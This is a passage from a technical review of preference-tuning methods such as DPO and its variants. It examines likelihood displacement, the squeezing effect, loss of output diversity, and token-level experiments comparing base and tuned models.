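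Yang and colleagues also report that at $f = 0.95$ the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, so the difference is about 1.4 nats per token. This confirms that the method works as designed, but it isn't independent evidence of quality. Their win-rate test has a similar weakness, because the judge saw a reference answer from the dataset and scored each model partly on how close it came to that answer.

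Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty used to derive DPO. Write $t$ for a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty is the average of $t \log t$ over the reference model's responses. Their paper, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, generalizes the penalty by averaging a function $f(t)$ instead (unrelated to the factor in DPO-Shift). This changes the implicit reward from $\beta \log t$ to $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$.

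They prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the preference data. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37, where it is negative. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty in the weaker problem by shifting probability from the responses in the data to responses that carry no penalty. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs, the best policy gives every response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its original probability. A function whose lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above removes this incentive. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

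The SquaredPO loss uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which gives an implicit reward of $\beta (\log t)/t$. Dividing by $t$ makes the implicit reward drop much faster as a response becomes less likely. A response whose log-probability has fallen by 2 nats has an implicit reward of $-2\beta$ in DPO and about $-14.8\beta$ in SquaredPO.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between Reddit summaries for four passes through the data, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass kept losing probability in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%, and chosen responses still lost probability on average, but far less than with DPO. The reference model had not gone through SFT on these summaries, so the forward-KL argument doesn't readily explain why DPO made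 chosen responses less likely.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the starting model's at any point. One reason may be that Pipano and colleagues used a standard DPO beta of 0.01 without tuning it for the new loss. At that beta, reaching a margin of 2 takes a log-ratio difference of 200 nats in DPO. In SquaredPO, the rejected response's log-probability only has to fall by about 4 nats if the chosen response's stays the same. The two losses so allow very different amounts of drift at the same beta. Comparing them at equal KL would show whether SquaredPO's advantage comes from protecting the chosen responses or just from moving the model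 less.

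## Where the lost probability goes during DPO

When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that much of the probability goes to whatever output was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect. It is a proposed mechanism for likelihood displacement, and it implies that DPO will also lower the probability of text unrelated to the preference pairs.

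### Pushing down an unlikely token

DPO lowers a rejected response's log-probability by changing the scores that go into the softmax at each position. A gradient step of size $s$ against token $y$ changes the scores $z$ by

$$\Delta z_y = -s\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i$$

where $p$ is a token's current probability. The rejected token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its own probability. The most likely token gets the biggest boost, and unlikely tokens get almost none.

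Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows one step of size 1 against the least likely token, and the same step against the most likely one:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008, but A's probability rises by 0.103. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Pushing down A instead raises B, C and D.

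For a small step, a token $i$ other than the rejected token $y$ gains probability only if $p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$. In the example, the sum of squares is 0.538. When D is the rejected token, the left side is 0.21 for B, so B loses probability. When A is the rejected token, the left side is 0.71 even for D, so D gains. A more peaked distribution has a larger sum of squares, and a less likely rejected token makes the left side smaller, so squeezing is worst when a confident model is trained to reject an already unlikely token. Ren and Sutherland describe both effects as general trends. They also prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises.

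The same effect appeared in a simulated classifier with 50 classes that was confident about only a few of them. A training step to lower the probability of its most likely class moved probability to the other confident classes. When the step instead targeted a class with a probability of about one in 100,000, only the most likely class gained probability, and even the other confident classes lost much of theirs.

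This arithmetic leaves out the push on the chosen response. If B is the chosen token and D the rejected one, and both follow the same text, the two pushes cancel for every other token's score. B then rises to 0.407, and A falls to 0.523. In a real pair, the preceding texts differ after the first token where the responses diverge, so the pushes cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when these texts are dissimilar, but they leave a detailed analysis of the two pushes to later work.

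*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. The loss on pairs with these answers is small, but DPO often doesn't shrink their gradient enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

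### What happens to a probe set

To test the theory on language models, Ren and Sutherland scored a fixed collection of responses, called a probe set, throughout training. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, from either UltraFeedback or the dialogue dataset Anthropic-HH. For 500 of the training prompts they prepared 14 responses each:

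- the chosen response, the rejected response, and three rewordings of each
- the model's own answer before fine-tuning
- three pieces of unrelated English, including preferred answers to other prompts
- two scrambled sequences, one made from the chosen response's words and one from the words of a generated sentence

One of the three rewordings kept the meaning but changed the format, and another kept the format but changed the meaning. Ren and Sutherland computed the average log-probability of each type every 25 updates.

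During SFT, the chosen responses kept becoming more likely, and so did preferred answers to other training prompts. During DPO, every type of response tracked eventually became less likely, although the chosen responses often became more likely at first. Rewordings of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected ones, even though neither was in the training data. DPO's effects on the chosen and rejected responses therefore spread to similar text, but that doesn't explain why unrelated text also became less likely.

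They found the missing probability by recording the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

That sum measures how confident the model is at each position along the chosen response. It is not the log-probability of anything the model would write, because the preceding text always comes from the chosen response and the top token at a position can change between checkpoints. For a 100-token response, the change would mean that the top token's typical probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53. The log-probabilities of whole responses can't show a transfer like this, because a response at −150 nats has practically no probability to lose.

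Longer SFT before DPO made the later decline steeper. The theory predicts this, since SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and the rejected responses even less likely. It also predicts less squeezing when the rejected responses come from the policy itself, because the policy already gives those responses a higher probability. Ren and Sutherland didn't track on-policy runs, where the responses change from one round to the next. On-policy data doesn't fully prevent displacement, though. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the model wrote both responses in every pair, and DPO still made refusals less common.

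### Comparing objectives on Pythia-410M

*Gradient-Gated DPO* uses a similar probe set to compare objectives. It trains Pythia-410M on 5,001 Anthropic-HH pairs for five passes and measures three changes from the SFT model. The first is the change in the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities, in nats and not multiplied by beta. The second is the average log-ratio over the chosen responses and their rewordings, and the third is the same average over unrelated and scrambled text.

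| Objective | Change in gap | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, unlikely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Ranking the methods by the gap alone would put DPO and DPO-Shift first, although they lowered the log-probability of the chosen and unrelated text most. Under DPO, the most likely tokens along the text gained 5.85 nats, which matches the squeezing effect. IPO and the first gated version reached the same gap, but IPO lowered the log-probability of unrelated text more than five times as much.

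The unrelated figure includes random sequences of words, and making these less likely does no harm in itself. Its fall of 27.55 nats is therefore better read as a sign that probability has become concentrated than as a measure of lost ability.

Cal-DPO comes from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*. It adds a target for each response's log-ratio to the preference loss. With $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the chosen and rejected log-ratios, the loss on a pair is

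$$-\log\sigma(h^+ - h^-) + \left(h^+ - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(h^- + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5 nats. The squared terms dominate early in training because each initially pulls its log-ratio towards its target with a gradient of 10, while the preference term contributes 0.5. Cal-DPO therefore works largely by regressing the two log-ratios towards fixed values, and it resists both a drop in the chosen response's probability and too large a drop in the rejected response's.

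Gate-DPO instead weakens the push on a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^+ - g\,h^-]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(q - \tau)\big)$$

In the whole-response version, $q$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. At a mean of 0.2 the gate is 0.99, so training is almost ordinary DPO. The gate falls to 0.5 at a mean of 0.1 and 0.08 at a mean of 0.05, and it can't go below 0.007. In the other version, $q$ is the tenth percentile of the response's token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005, so the gate never goes below 0.438.

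The training program treats $g$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so the gradients don't push the policy to change the gate. The gate also affects the chosen response indirectly. When the rejected response's probability falls, the drop adds less to the gated margin, so the pair keeps more weight and training raises the chosen response's probability for longer.

It isn't clear whether the gates help because they single out unlikely responses. The two gates behave differently on very unlikely responses but gave similar results, and both averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 during training. DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, gave results so close to DPO's that its factor was probably near 1. A run with a constant factor of about 0.65 would be a fairer test of whether the gate has to depend on the response.

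The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate test of the threshold, with the same model and the same amount of training, the paper reports that DPO changed the chosen log-probability by −4.84 rather than −11.90, and that the whole-response gate changed it by +3.50 rather than +1.17. The direction is the same in both tests.

Results on larger models vary widely. On Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 6.24 nats for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by only 0.88 nats for LLaMA-7B, so the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by less than 1 nat. Squeezing may not have appeared in LLaMA-7B because DPO hardly changed the model.

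Gate-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 11.82 nats for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback. A rise that large isn't necessarily good, because Shi and colleagues got their best answers at intermediate chosen log-probabilities, not the highest.

### Sharpness-aware training

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and changes the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the parameters a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters don't raise the loss much.

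To explain why this should reduce squeezing, Luo and colleagues analyse a classifier like the one in Ren and Sutherland's simulation. They take the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target, and split it into components along the directions in which the loss curves. One update multiplies component $e_k$ by a factor that depends on the curvature $\lambda_k$ in its direction:

$$e_k \leftarrow \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2]\big)\,e_k$$

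Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the squared length of the classifier's input features, and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled $\rho$. Lowering a response's probability corresponds to a negative $\eta$, so each factor exceeds 1 and the components grow, fastest where the curvature is high. If $\eta\mu$ is −0.5, then without SAM a component with curvature 0.4 grows by 20% per step and one with curvature 0.1 grows by 5%. With SAM and $\tilde\rho$ = −1, they grow by 12% and 4.5%, so SAM slows the high-curvature component more.

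The theory requires $\rho$ to have the same sign as the learning rate. DPO programs use a positive learning rate and put the minus sign in the loss, so a positive $\rho$ works for both responses in practice.

Ordinary SAM nearly doubles training time because it needs a second full pass through the model. Luo and colleagues change only the output layer in the first step, which adds just 2% to 3%. On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the log-probabilities of chosen responses, slowed the fall of the rejected ones, and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability.

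### Whether the answers improved

Ren and Sutherland tested a remedy of their own, which trains on both the chosen and the rejected responses during SFT. The rejected responses then start DPO with a higher probability, so pushing them down should cause less squeezing. They applied this to Qwen1.5-1.8B, followed it with ordinary DPO, and had two models judge its answers to about 1,000 test prompts against those of a model with standard SFT:

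| Passes of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT made answers slightly worse at first and better after DPO, as the theory predicts. The judges' estimates of the improvement differ, and at two passes Claude's figure is within one standard error of 50%. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, which were rarer with their method, so the table may understate its advantage. The extra SFT improved log-probabilities less in the Pythia-410M experiments. It reduced the fall in the log-probability of unrelated text from 27.55 to 20.27 nats, but that of chosen responses fell by 12.20 nats, slightly more than with standard SFT.

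Luo and colleagues ran the broadest tests of answer quality. Adding SAM to DPO raised Mistral-7B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 19.0% to 23.1% and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.1% to 13.9%. On Pythia-2.8B, it raised the win rate against the SFT model from 84.2% to 89.6% for summaries and from 70.5% to 72.3% for dialogue. The dialogue gain depends on the choice of $\rho$, since the other three values they tried did worse than plain DPO.

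They also repeated the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT. DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, while DPO with SAM raised it to 81.4%. Keeping only the half of the pairs with the best CHES scores gave 84.6%, and combining that filter with SAM gave 93.2%. The methods rank in the same order on held-out prompts, but those rates are consistent with a test set of only 65 prompts, in which case SAM's advantage over plain DPO is three prompts.

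These gains don't prove that squeezing had made the answers worse. SAM often improves generalisation even in tasks without negative gradients, and here too it lowered the loss on held-out pairs. The cause of Cal-DPO's gains is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues report that it kept the chosen responses' implicit reward positive on a 7-billion-parameter model and beat DPO on reasoning benchmarks. But its targets also limit how far the policy can move, so milder settings of ordinary DPO might bring some of the same benefit.

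The evidence that Gate-DPO improves a model's answers is much weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged gated against ungated models on 30 prompts, and the gated model won all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. With 30 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 9 percentage points. The 32 results are also far from independent, because the comparisons share prompts and baselines. The reported win rates don't fit the described procedure either. Two runs of 30 forced choices give 60 decisions, and no whole number of wins out of 60 is 52.0% or 68.7%.

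The judges had to pick the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer, which was not necessarily the better one. Both kinds of model often repeated themselves. When asked to describe the sea from a beach, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. It still won, because the gated model had written about making a 3D model of a picture.

### Loss of output diversity

If tuning concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, answers to the same prompt should become more alike. Measuring this requires text sampled from the policy, so a probe set of fixed text is not enough.

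Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured it at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and computed the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning, and the Instruct models answer directly. Each figure below is a share of the base model's diversity:

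| Model line | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

DPO removed more than a third of the diversity that Instruct still had after SFT, but only about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Think had learned from the outputs of just two teacher models, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and used more varied data, which restored some of the diversity.

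SFT caused the larger loss of diversity in both lines, even though it doesn't push down rejected responses. Low diversity therefore isn't by itself evidence of squeezing, and measuring it only at the end of training can't show which stage caused it.

Not all of the loss is harmful, because some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, compared with only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

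In the Think line's stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting distinct words would have missed the drop. A judge still preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports less varied stories from instruction-tuned models than from base models, and variety mostly fell as the tuned models got larger. That comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate preference tuning either.

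*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, an earlier study by the same team, comes closer to isolating it. The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries and sampled 16 for each of 500 prompts. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.32 after ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model.

Diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 when a larger model had written all the preferred summaries. About 10% of the tuned models' summaries followed a template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. The larger model used the template at almost the same rate as the tuned models, so they had probably copied it. The judge compared one summary at a time with a human reference, so it couldn't detect the repetition. These models had some of the highest win rates in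 the study.

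## Which tokens change between the original and the tuned model

The KL divergence for a response adds up differences at hundreds of positions, so it can't show whether tuning changed every token a little or a few tokens completely. Researchers compare the original and tuned models one position at a time to tell these cases apart.

### Comparing two models on the same text

Several later studies follow a procedure from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*:

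1. The tuned model answers a prompt.
2. The original model processes the prompt and that answer. One forward pass gives its probabilities for the next token at every position, always following the tuned model's text up to that point.
3. The researcher compares the two models' distributions at each position. The measure can be a token's rank, its log-ratio, a KL divergence or the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

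Rounding errors can also swap the ranks of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. If the tuned model samples its answers, adding up the reverse KL over the positions gives the Rao-Blackwell estimate. Lin and colleagues instead used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so their figures describe one answer per prompt, not the range of answers the model can give.

These studies often compare the tuned model with the pretrained base model rather than with the SFT checkpoint where preference tuning began. The comparison then measures the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning.

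### What one model's text leaves out

The procedure shows how the original model would continue the tuned model's text, and this can differ greatly from how it would answer by itself. Base models often repeat the question or invent new ones. But when Lin and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 2 the opening "Thank you for asking! The", it answered fluently. After the tuned model's first few words, the two models may therefore agree on nearly every token, even though their own answers would have had little in common.

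The tuned model's text also omits what the model no longer writes, such as the unrelated text in Ren and Sutherland's probe set that DPO made less likely.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead compares the models on the base model's responses. After reinforcement learning, the tuned model ranked a different token first at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. At those positions, the tuned model's top token was on average about second in the base model's ranking, and the base model's entropy was 5 to 12 times higher than elsewhere. These figures leave out contexts that arise only after the tuned model has produced a token the base model would not have produced.

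Using both models' text covers both gaps, and it lets researchers estimate KL in both directions.

### *The Unlocking Spell* and its rank categories

Lin and colleagues sorted positions by how the base model ranked the token that the tuned model chose. The shares below are averages over 1,000 prompts, with the last two obtained by subtraction:

| Category | Rank under the base model | Share of positions |
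|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

For three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the paper reports a slightly lower share of shifted positions, 5% to 7%. Of the tuned models, only Llama-2-Chat had gone through RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT, yet much the same tokens shifted in all three. The study therefore provides little evidence about what preference tuning adds to SFT.

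Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and the first piece of "Remember", which introduced a closing reminder. Others belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, the base model, like the tuned one, ranked "Chihuahua" first.

The two models differed less later in an answer. Average KL fell, and the base model's probability for the chosen token rose, in places close to 1. This could mean that tuning mainly affects how answers begin, but a longer prefix also gives the base model more text to imitate.

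Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mostly teaches a model the style of an assistant and adds little knowledge. The share of shifted tokens is weak evidence for this by itself, because some tokens matter much more than others. A single "cannot" near the start can turn an answer into a refusal, and every token after it may count as unshifted. Lin and colleagues also had more direct evidence, since some untuned models given a fixed prompt with three example answers were rated as high as their tuned versions or higher.

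Like any measure based on rank, the categories also miss changes in confidence that leave the order of the tokens the same.

### Later measurements by rank and position

Later studies of other models found similar or smaller shifts. *PMoL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with their base models on more than 100,000 tokens each. The base model's top-ranked token matched the chat model's choice at 82.1% of positions for Qwen-7b-chat and 85.2% for Gemma-2-2b-it. Only about 2.5% of positions were shifted in either model. These comparisons measure the effects of SFT as well as preference tuning.

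*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same categories to models trained to reason. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. GRPO changed the base model's ranking much less.

Lin and colleagues reported that KL declines along the answer, but Liu, Xu and colleagues saw no clear decline. They judged this from plots and from answers with the shifted tokens coloured in, without a statistical test, so noise could have hidden a modest trend. Differences in the models or prompts could also explain the disagreement.

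Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about preference tuning itself in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, because they compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same model after further preference tuning. They trained it with five objectives, including DPO, IPO and KTO, on about 2,700 pairs of short biographies in which the preferred one had fewer factual errors. They counted a token as shifted if its rank changed at all. This definition is much looser than Lin and colleagues', so the two sets of counts can't be compared.

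Shifted tokens were almost three times as common on new biography prompts as on open-ended questions about other topics. DPO also raised the share of correct facts more in biographies (from 82.1% to 87.4%) than on the other topics (from 60.4% to 62.4%). Measuring drift on biographies alone would therefore have overestimated how much the model had changed on other topics.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that preference tuning generalises poorly because it changes the model too little on unfamiliar questions, not because it teaches the model bad behaviour. Their measurements support this for the open-ended questions, where accuracy barely changed. They did not count shifted tokens on the other two sets of unfamiliar questions, and some of the results there are hard to reconcile with so small a change. For example, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, its accuracy on questions with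 a false premise fell from 82.9% to 56.0%.

### *Sparse but Critical*

The most detailed comparison by position concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied Qwen2.5-32B before and after training that rewarded correct final answers. There were no preference pairs and no learned reward model. They looked at two tuned versions of the model:

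- SimpleRL uses GRPO with fairly tight limits on how far the policy can move.
- DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. It also has a looser upper limit on how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability.

Researchers sampled 32 answers to each problem in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from each tuned model and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model at every token position. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The patterns were similar for other models and for a set of graduate-level science questions.

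These shares look larger than they otherwise might because the main figures use truncated distributions, which keep only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.7. This truncation matches how the models generated text. If one token has a probability of 0.75 in the base model and 0.99 in the tuned model, truncation leaves only that token in both, so the divergence is zero. Without truncation, it would be about 0.08 nats if all the remaining probability were on one other token. Meng, Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions.

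SFT changed many more positions. The SFT model had learned from 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning. It diverged more from the base model throughout its answers and more often chose tokens outside the base model's top three. The two kinds of training used different data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the SFT objective from that of imitating another model's text. The same problem affects comparisons of how much SFT and reinforcement learning make models forget.

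On average, divergence was highest near the start of an answer, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, though individual answers varied widely. A token's identity was a poor predictor of whether it had changed. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had very low divergence.

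The tuned models rarely gave the highest probability to a token that was unlikely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1 nats, the tuned model's top token was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. At about 30% of these positions the top token had not changed, so they would count as unshifted under Lin and colleagues' categories despite their high divergence.

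Meng, Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, one with the usual upper limit on updates and one with a tighter limit. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged, but the largest divergences were larger.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether a token change affects the answer, which divergence alone doesn't show, Meng, Huang and colleagues ran both models side by side. One model supplied each token by default, but wherever the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exceeded a threshold, the other model supplied the token instead. The default model then continued from the altered text.

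They did this in both directions. Putting the tuned model's tokens into the base model's answers tests whether a few choices are enough to produce the improvement. Putting the base model's tokens into the tuned model's answers tests whether the improvement depends on them. The table gives the number of swaps it took to reach roughly the other model's accuracy, leaving out cases in which the second model supplied the same token anyway:

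| Contest and training | Direction of swap | Share of tokens | Tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | tuned into base | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base into tuned | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | tuned into base | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | base into tuned | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
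| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | tuned into base | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base into tuned | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | tuned into base | 6.47% | 230 | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base into tuned | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | below 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of permitted swaps grew, so the improvement did not depend on a single token. The first few swaps had a measurable effect even when the default model generated everything after them.

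Some of this follows from the design. With a threshold of zero, the tuned model would supply every token at which the two differ, so the result would be the tuned model itself. Meng, Huang and colleagues prove a related bound for a KL version of the rule. If the KL is at most $\varepsilon$ at every unswapped position, the mixture's KL from the model that supplies the swaps is at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 950 positions, the bound is 28.5 nats, which is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The small number of swaps is therefore an empirical finding. Accuracy rose much more slowly when the program took DAPO's tokens at random positions instead of choosing the positions by divergence.

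The shares are approximate. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats, depending on the training method, the contest and the direction of the swap. The program also sampled from the second model more often than the table indicates. In the first row, it sampled about 75 tokens per answer from the tuned model, and about half of them matched the token that the base model would have written.

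The swaps into the tuned model are harder to interpret. Most of the base model's tokens were sensible, and a human reader would often have thought them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. But accuracy could fall either because the tuned model lost a good choice or because it had to continue from text it would not have written. Swapping in the same number of base-model tokens at random positions would help to distinguish these explanations, but Meng, Huang and colleagues report a random control only for swaps into the base model.

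They also tried to use the finding in training, by giving more weight in the update to tokens with a high KL from the previous policy. This raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving more weight to low-KL tokens instead raised it to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't show that high-KL tokens are the better ones to emphasize.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar test with a simpler rule. They generated answers with Qwen3-4B-Base, but used the most likely token from a GRPO-trained version wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the tuned model. The replacements recovered 90.5% of the improvement from tuning, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

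They then separated the effect of the first token from that of the rest. The tuned model began its answers with "Alright", and every answer from the mixture began with that word too. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a gain equal to 35% of the full improvement. The later swaps added another 5.2 percentage points.

A second control tested whether the swaps helped only by replacing random sampling with a deterministic choice. The program used the base model's most likely token at the same kind of position, after the same opening. Accuracy was 14.7%, so most of the benefit of the later swaps came from the tuned model's preferences.

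The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, while the tuned model solved 61.4%. Some of the tuned model's remaining drift may therefore have reduced the range of its solutions while adding little to its accuracy.

### Why an average can hide the decisive changes

Two tuned models can have the same average KL per token but differ in how the change is spread across tokens. Suppose each has a reverse KL of 20 nats over a 1,000-token answer, or 0.02 nats per token. In the first model, the KL is the same at every position, so by Pinsker's inequality no more than 10% of the probability has moved at any of them. In the second, five positions have 4 nats each and the rest have none. A KL of 4 nats can mean that the tuned model always picks a token to which the original gave a probability of about 2%.

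Such changes affect the average per token even less when answers are long. If a base model began 1% of its answers with "Alright" and the tuned model began all of them that way, the first position would contribute 4.6 nats. The tuned model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote about 6,500 tokens per answer, so the average would rise by only 0.0007 nats per token. A developer watching the average would probably not notice this, although forcing the same word on the base model produced about a third of the improvement in that experiment.

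Measurements of real models are closer to the second case. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which also concerns reinforcement learning and mathematical text, the top 5% of tokens account for 49.9% of the total change in log-probability, and the top 10% for 70.3%. On average, tokens in the top 5% therefore changed about 19 times as much as the rest.

The same source reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between the size of a token's change and the model's entropy at that position. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a token with a probability of 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 nats. *Sparse but Critical* finds that SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, but that DAPO also overrode some confident predictions, which checking only high-entropy positions would miss.

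Percentiles show how divergence is distributed across tokens better than the mean does. Meng, Huang and colleagues measured divergence at successive checkpoints of one DAPO run, always using the final model's answers. The 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones, while most positions stayed nearly unchanged. The set of high-divergence positions resembled the final set only late in training, so an early checkpoint would have been a poor guide to which tokens would change most.

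A full list of the tokens where the two models differ doesn't show which changes matter. Reading the changed tokens isn't a reliable way to find out, because swaps between words that looked interchangeable affected accuracy.

### An equivalent test for preference tuning

These swapping experiments all concern reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They don't show that preference tuning also works through a few decisive tokens, or that any damage it does is concentrated in as few.

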